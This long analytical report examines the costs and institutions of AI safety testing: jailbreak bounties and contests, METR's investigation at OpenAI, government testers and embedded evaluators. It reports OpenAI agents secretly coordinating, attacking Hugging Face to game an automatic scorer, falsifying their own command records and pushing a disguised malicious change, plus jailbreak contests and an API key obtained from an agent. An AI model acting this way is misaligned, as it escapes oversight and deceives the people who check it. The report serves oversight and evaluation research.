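In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of safeguards for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants or teams cleared all eight levels and shared $55,000, and the rest received nothing. The prize money averaged just under $15 per hour worked by all participants. At $77 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range, the same hours would have cost Anthropic about $285,000.

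Some people enter these contests for reasons other than money, such as enjoyment of the puzzle. Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the challenge began, so the earliest contestants started without any promise of payment. Gray Swan and UK AISI offered the top ten people in their 2025 contest fast-tracked job interviews, which could be worth far more than the prizes.

Bounties are a good way to find talent that a developer looking for a contractor might easily overlook. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

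Prizes are a less reliable way to get a particular person's time. A virologist with a job and bills to pay has little reason to spend several weeks competing for a prize they may not win. Contests are also getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep them interested.

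Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the relaunched Arena includes lessons for beginners. The Arena opened its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The larger prizes may attract more people, but newcomers will need training before they can find much.

### How prizes direct the search

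OpenAI's top reward for a software flaw, before bonuses, is more than 13 times its top reward for a safety problem. Someone who can find both has more to gain from looking for software flaws, even if a hijacked agent could do as much damage as a software flaw. The Effective Altruism Forum post reported that OpenAI had paid for only six safety findings. The average award over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggested that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly.

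The post also objects to the requirement that an attack work half the time, since a terrorist might need it to work only once. The objection is strong for weapons, where one good answer could do lasting harm. But models sometimes fail by chance, and a developer that paid for every one-off failure would receive many reports it couldn't reproduce or fix. A better rule might require less consistency as the possible harm increases.

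Anthropic pays only for the first report of a software flaw that it can reproduce, so a tester who spends a week on a flaw earns nothing if someone else reports it an hour earlier. This encourages testers to hurry and to keep their methods from one another. The 2025 Gray Swan contest also rewarded speed. Its top five contestants each had 924 successes, so the organisers ranked them by how quickly they reached that total.

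### The cost of sorting reports

A developer saves money on the search but still has to work out which reports are real, and generative AI has made this much harder. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), large numbers of poor or invented reports have overwhelmed companies and open-source projects, and some have suspended their bounties. An engineer may need hours to disprove a plausible report that someone can now produce in minutes.

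Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved some of the checking of reports back to the tester. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every software flaw and may close false reports from AI or automated scanners without investigating further. OpenAI's new bonus for high-quality reports has a similar purpose, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers find the cause.

Large contests depend on automatic judging. If an expert had spent ten minutes on each of the 67,634 submissions in Gray Swan's follow-up, judging would have taken about 11,300 hours and, at $77 an hour, cost roughly $870,000, more than 20 times the prize pool. In the 2025 contest, software judged the entries first and UK AISI staff reviewed appeals.

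Automatic graders make mistakes, but not necessarily many. In Anthropic's public challenge, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

### When nobody wins

Before its public challenge, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the safeguards in a private bounty. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, which showed that the task was hard for a fairly large group of motivated people. It didn't show that the task was impossible or that the product would be equally safe. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic changed it.

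The public challenge shows how easily a smaller group could have missed a weakness. One of its 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the private bounty had had the same 1-in-339 chance, there would still have been about a 58% chance that none of them found one. This calculation is only illustrative, because the systems and questions differed and instant feedback made the public challenge easier. Skill also varies, so adding one expert may help more than adding a hundred beginners.

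A bounty that no one wins can also hide partial failures. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the private bounty. He argued that a method that got answers to only some of the ten questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. An attacker may need only one of the answers. But a universal jailbreak is much more useful to someone who needs help with many steps, and Anthropic expects biological misuse to involve that kind of help.

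The size of the prize also matters. Someone who found a jailbreak worth more than $15,000 to a criminal had a financial reason not to report it, and some of the best testers may have decided that the reward didn't justify the effort. Anthropic at least published the number of participants and the hours they spent, which let outsiders judge how serious the search was. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was doubling its biology prize, it did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won.

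## METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI and its computing bill

In the summer of 2026, METR, the nonprofit evaluator, went to OpenAI to investigate damage done by AI agents. Three people spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing. In a bounty or contest, people attack a model and report what they find. In an investigation like this one, they have to work out what agents have already done, and the agents' records may be too long for anyone to read.

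### How METR came to investigate

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, roughly a third of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

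According to METR's *Updates*, METR published a guide on 28 July to how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. It wanted the researchers to establish what the agents had done and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation.

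Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back for two more two-day visits, the last on a weekend. They published their report on 26 August.

### The evidence

On the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could have missed agents that used the message board for other purposes. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

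The extra visits let the investigators correct mistakes. For example, they had seen the word "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually referring to an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

OpenAI also gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board, which the agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. Most entries were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they had more than 70,000 messages and files.

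Wijk and colleagues checked how much was missing by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the share they could see was a little over 90%.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while secretly running another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this trick, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful uses, which would have been harder to spot.

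The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any further data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident, so they could read what its agents had done but couldn't test how it would behave in a slightly different situation.

### What the agreement left out

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's guide, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

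OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. In a talk at the security conference Black Hat, it said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the investigation, which also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, the state of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its planned fixes. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't show whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

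OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR and Redwood could describe the terms of the work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation in the text. They reported that it had not. OpenAI limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

The investigators also worried that a harsh report on OpenAI would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR needed OpenAI's invitation and would need another for the next incident, whereas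 the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, doesn't need one from an airline.

### The bill

METR charged OpenAI no fee, because its standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments, but it did accept API credits. The investigators used the credits to read and analyse the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The $400,000 comes to about $67,000 per day on site, or about $22,000 per investigator per day if all three worked all six days. A Mercor red-teamer earning $77 an hour would make $616 in an eight-hour day, about 1/36 of the per-investigator figure.

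That comparison exaggerates the gap, because researchers like these can earn much more than a Mercor contractor and also worked on the report between visits. The table shows how much both factors could change the comparison. Its higher daily rate, $3,400, is $850,000 a year, the top of Anthropic's advertised pay range for its frontier red team, divided by 250 working days. The longer period assumes that all three people worked every weekday from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August.

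| Assumed labour | Daily pay | Total pay | Computing as a share of pay plus computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days on site, three people | $616 | $11,000 | 97% |
| Six days on site, three people | $3,400 | $61,000 | 87% |
| 21 weekdays, three people | $616 | $39,000 | 91% |
| 21 weekdays, three people | $3,400 | $214,000 | 65% |

Computing therefore cost more than labour, even under assumptions that raise labour's share. The table leaves out the time of OpenAI's employees, nine of whom spoke with the investigators in some depth while others assembled data. Including that time would lower computing's share, as would valuing the credits at OpenAI's cost of running the model, which was presumably less than the price it charges customers.

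### Why the reading cost more than the readers

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. In English prose, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. If the average transcript had only one million tokens, all 1,300 would contain about 975 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 32 years of full-time work. At $77 an hour, this would cost $5 million.

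The computing cost an average of about $308 per transcript, the price of four hours of a Mercor red-teamer's time. In four hours, that person could read about 8% of a million-token transcript, so the computing was much cheaper than human reading. The computing bill was larger than the wage bill because it covered a large amount of reading that the investigators could not have hired people to do.

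The investigators also needed to go through the transcripts more than once. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search for agents that were interested in altering their records, then for agents that had done so. In other searches, it sorted messages by subject or traced who had given instructions to whom. The model often divided a search among many copies of itself, each of which used tokens.

The investigators needed speed as well as credits to do all this in two-day visits. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute. At that rate, on the assumption above, one pass through the transcripts would have taken at least half an hour. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third, which cut the minimum to about three minutes. The investigators also had to ask for a version of the model without its usual computer-security filters, which had interfered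 with the analysis of material about hacking. They could not have bought either change without OpenAI's cooperation.

Testing agents on long tasks has a similar cost problem, even when nobody reads the transcripts. An agent normally has to process the record of its earlier steps to choose the next one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the agent has processed about 5 million tokens in total. After 1,000 steps, the record is ten times as long, but the total is about 500 million tokens, a hundred times as much.

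Real bills usually grow more slowly than this, because developers charge less for text that a model has recently processed and agents can summarise or discard old material. But testers also have to run each task several times and use longer tasks as models improve. Stopping the agents early saves money, but it may lead testers to underestimate what the model can do, as the UK AISI hacking tests suggested.

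### What the investigators still had to check

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than 55 pages per investigator per day at OpenAI. Checking it was hard because the agents' messages made little sense without their context. One analysis missed a large amount of data needed for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

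Wijk and colleagues also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested the agent's behaviour might be less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved.

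The choice of model made this problem worse. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to describe the misconduct of its own copies. They caught no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have caught any. A competitor's model might have been more neutral, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to that competitor. Running a downloadable model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided this, but the analysis might have been weaker.

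The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. They also thought that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Buying more computing would have let them ask more questions, but the same three people would have had more pages to check.

### The price of two months

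In *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*, dated 14 October 2026, METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million. Over 60 days, that is about $167,000 a day, two and a half times the daily computing bill for its six-day investigation at OpenAI.

Wages are unlikely to explain most of the increase, since ten researchers paid $3,400 a day for 42 working days would cost about $1.4 million. A longer investigation could also take on the expensive questions that the first one left out. For example, to find out whether a particular stage of training caused the agents to cooperate in cheating, researchers might have to repeat part of that training with changes and then run many agents again.

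For a leading developer, $10 million is a small sum. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $10 million roughly every 78 minutes.

Revenue leaves out expenses, though, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The comparison also covers only one investigation. A developer with an incident every month would face a bill of over $120 million a year, still less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would also have to give outsiders access to its records and have its own researchers answer their questions, perhaps while those researchers were trying to fix the problem.

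### Who pays METR

METR could not easily pay such a bill itself. It has relied on donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), this was its share of about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.

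METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) divided most of the organisation's work into three parts: measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, and studying how well developers can monitor their agents. It said each part could use about $5 million in funding in 2026, or $15 million in all. The computing for the six-day OpenAI investigation would have used 8% of one part's annual budget. A two-month investigation would cost at least twice that budget.

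Donors responded with much larger sums, and in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on incident investigations and on research into monitoring, autonomous agents, and AI systems that speed up their own development. At $10 million each, seven investigations would use nearly all of it.

The money arrived when METR was struggling to keep up. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement from around May 2026 in which METR called itself "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. It said it was having trouble building tests fast enough, answering developers' safety claims and carrying out all the assessments companies and governments requested. These difficulties match the work METR was taking on, though an organisation seeking donations has a reason to stress its needs. Between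 March and June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Donated computing keeps METR's cash costs down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it free tokens and access to models, which it uses for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, and it can spend each company's credits only on that company's models. The gifts also make METR less independent of developers than its refusal of fees suggests. If a developer stopped giving credits, METR could use donors' money to pay for the developer's public models, but it couldn't buy access to models the developer doesn't sell.

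### The stolen credits

METR (2026) disclosed the size of one such gift after thieves used it. In March 2026, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, leaving it open to anyone on the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for its API key, the secret code that lets a program use a model and identifies the account to charge.

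Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free. The key worked only on public models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information.

The theft averaged about $29,000 a day, less than half the daily computing bill for the OpenAI investigation four months later. Spending that much would soon attract attention at an ordinary small nonprofit, but METR's staff were used to experiments that consumed huge numbers of tokens, and to confusing error messages about usage limits when they tested unreleased models. Because METR wasn't paying, there was no bill to question and no natural ceiling on spending. The account also didn't let METR set a limit on the key.

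In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, attempted to trick staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses in its public systems. METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it assessed the attack. Around the same time, an independent researcher found a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished results, including some sensitive ones METR had put in the database by accident. METR paid the researcher a bounty and found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw.

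METR has since added spending alerts where possible, separated its public website from its internal systems, hired a head of security and increased its use of an outside security firm. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. These are continuing expenses for an organisation with access to several developers' unreleased models, and it can't pay for them with free credits.

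## Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

Governments can pay for testing out of taxes, whereas METR relies on donors and free credits from developers. The two main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a much smaller American centre in the Commerce Department.

### The British institute's budget and work

UK AISI's funding of £66 million a year looks fairly secure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the government had set aside £240 million for the institute, enough for more than three and a half years at that rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million in October 2026, enough for almost two more years.

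The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) said in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

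UK AISI can't give every model this much attention, and its early account of its methods described a system of tiers. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and a report. A worrying or surprising result led to a second tier, one or two weeks of manual work with some expert red-teaming. The institute kept full expert red-teaming for large jumps in ability or worrying results from the second tier. This saves experts' time, but they may never see a danger that the automated tests miss. UK AISI said it did not yet know how reliably a lighter tier could stand in for a heavier one.

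### Pay and terms

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job, which closed to applicants on 30 September 2026, resembles red-teaming jobs at AI developers. The team attacks the safeguards on frontier models, builds tools to automate the attacks and shares its findings with the developers. It wants people who have done research on language models, preferably with publications at leading conferences.

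| Level | Advertised salary | Base salary within it | Employer's pension contribution | Salary at $1.30 to the pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | About £11,500 | $84,500–$97,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | About £13,700 | $110,500–$123,500 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | About £17,900 | $136,500–$149,500 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | About £21,600 | $162,500–$175,500 |
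| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | About £21,600 | $188,500 |

The rest of the salary is a "technical talent allowance", which the AI Security Institute describes as ordinary pay under a civil service name. The government contributes 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, to the employee's pension. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 doesn't raise the base salary, so it adds nothing to the pension contribution.

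These salaries have not kept up with a fast-rising market. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then known, advertised £85,000 to £135,000 for levels 4 to 6, the same range as in 2026. At the bottom of level 4, base pay rose by £4,860 and the allowance fell by the same amount, so staff there gained a better pension but no extra pay.

UK AISI still pays well by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job in offensive AI security in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. UK AISI's lowest salary is about £13,500 above the top of that range.

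Developers pay much more than UK AISI, whose top salary is about $189,000. OpenAI's range for cyber red-teamers starts at $198,000, and pay on Anthropic's safeguards red team starts at $320,000. Those are American jobs, and the same companies may pay less in London. The pension contribution would bring UK AISI's top package to about $217,000, but OpenAI's offer also includes equity.

### Why people take the job

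UK AISI offers its staff access to several companies' models before release, whereas a tester at OpenAI mostly sees OpenAI's. Staff also have plenty of computing power, work with national-security specialists, can publish research and have no product to launch. Their findings can reach the top of government quickly because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

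Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These appointments, and growth to more than 100 technical staff, show that the institute can attract people who could earn more elsewhere, but not how many candidates turned it down or how long employees stay.

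Some jobs are temporary. The 2024 advertisement offered loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months, in which people work for the institute while keeping their job elsewhere. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement was for people who could work at least four days a week for at least 24 months. Such terms help the institute recruit specialists who would never leave their careers permanently. But these specialists take their experience with them when they go, and someone who expects to return to an AI company may be reluctant to offend it.

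Security vetting also limits who can do the most sensitive work. The institute can hire people of any nationality, and not every job needs a high clearance. But the two middle clearance levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from San Francisco for a 24-month job might not qualify for a middle level until the job was ending.

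UK AISI also pays people it doesn't employ. The UK government set up a £5 million Challenge Fund, led by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes a larger fund, supported by foundations, other public bodies and Amazon Web Services, for research on keeping AI systems under control. These grants mainly fund safety research, which helps with the next model's tests only indirectly. The red team can work with Gray Swan, the institute's partner in the 2025 prize contest, on attacks against models.

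### The American centre

The American centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it more responsibility for national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

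The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), put the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give the centre more money, counted about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

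A budget of $15 million would cover about 43 technical employees for a year if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors. IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, including a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. Special hiring rules allow higher salaries, and IFP says the centre would have to offer them to senior researchers to compete with industry.

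The centre has still secured a lot of access to models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier ones. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

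The American centre's 40 evaluations, done on a fraction of UK AISI's budget, can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations and a quick automated test may count the same as weeks of expert work. The American evaluations also relied on people from other parts of the government, whose pay may not come out of the centre's budget.

### Specialists from other agencies

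Few people know both how nuclear weapons work and how to test a language model, and much of what they know is classified. The US centre brings together experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST, these experts can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback.

IFP expects the centre to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories. A weapons scientist could then write the questions and judge the answers while the centre's staff handled the model. Other agencies can also lend the centre employees without charge or pay it to run evaluations for them.

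This arrangement suits nuclear questions especially well, because the government already employs the experts and no marketplace could supply them. It is a less reliable way to staff a testing programme, because the Department of Energy has its own work for these scientists and a developer may want an answer within a week. IFP considers staff loans too piecemeal to support even a minimal version of the centre.

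### Reporting to the White House

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press also reported other departures but did not say how many.

Around the time of the April firing, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under both men. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department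 showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions.

In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

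The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure American leadership in the technology.

None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. An administration also has good reasons to want its testers nearby, since it may need their advice within hours of a serious incident. The larger problem is that outsiders have less and less to check, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The latest assessments listed by NIST include one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. If the centre softened its findings on an American model and kept the report private, the public couldn't know.

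UK AISI still publishes findings that could embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. It has also reported on an AI agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of the institute's own tests.

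The AI Security Institute has been blunt with ministers too. In late November it warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office published the institute's letter to Andy Burnham the day after it was dated. But publishing it suited Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI, so it is weaker evidence of how his government would treat an unwelcome warning.

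### What public money can't buy

Developers don't pay government testers, but they can refuse them access to a model before its release. In a parliamentary debate in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government spokesperson said that developers respected UK AISI and "that is why it has early access". The American centre's work with companies is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, and so is the White House Accord. Both bodies can test a model without the developer's permission once it is public.

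Public funding doesn't remove other ties to the industry. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on detecting biological threats, so the credits are less of a conflict than they would be for a body that judged the two companies' models. But they will still give the government a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

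A change of government can also disrupt the work. UK AISI is a directorate of DSIT, which Burnham's new government decided to replace with a larger business and science department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. Separately, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting in July went unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

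A larger budget would help the American centre most. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million IFP considers the minimum for useful work. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. That estimate may be too low, because IFP assumes that most tests will last years before they need major updates. Some biology and hacking tests now become too easy for models within months or even weeks.

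Hiring would probably be harder than finding the money. About $52 million of IFP's $84 million is for the centre's four main areas of work. If all of that were spent on staff at $350,000 each, the centre would employ about 150 people, a large number compared with the few hundred Brundage and colleagues estimated for all nonprofits and government institutes. Unless the centre trained newcomers or hired people from developers, it would have to take many of its recruits from METR, SecureBio and UK AISI.

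## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and their conflicts of interest

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By the end of November both companies had reached agreements with evaluators, but OpenAI's offered much less access than Altman had promised.

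### Who went to Anthropic

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's annual funding, though some of the money could go on training and software instead of tests.

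In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders, so a team of six is a large commitment. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

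The French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

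METR could still share its main conclusions freely and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

### Who went to OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

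Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that training encourages this behavior, that tests can provoke it, and that it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models. They will also check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

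METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can choose its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also made a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring, according to the announcement as Mowshowitz quotes it.

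Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work, and the description supports that view.

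Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Apollo also considers its terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Other researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

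OpenAI has described this as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no fee | Transluce and METR take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
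| Access | Employee-like for METR, including internal tools | Selected models, records and staff for each project |
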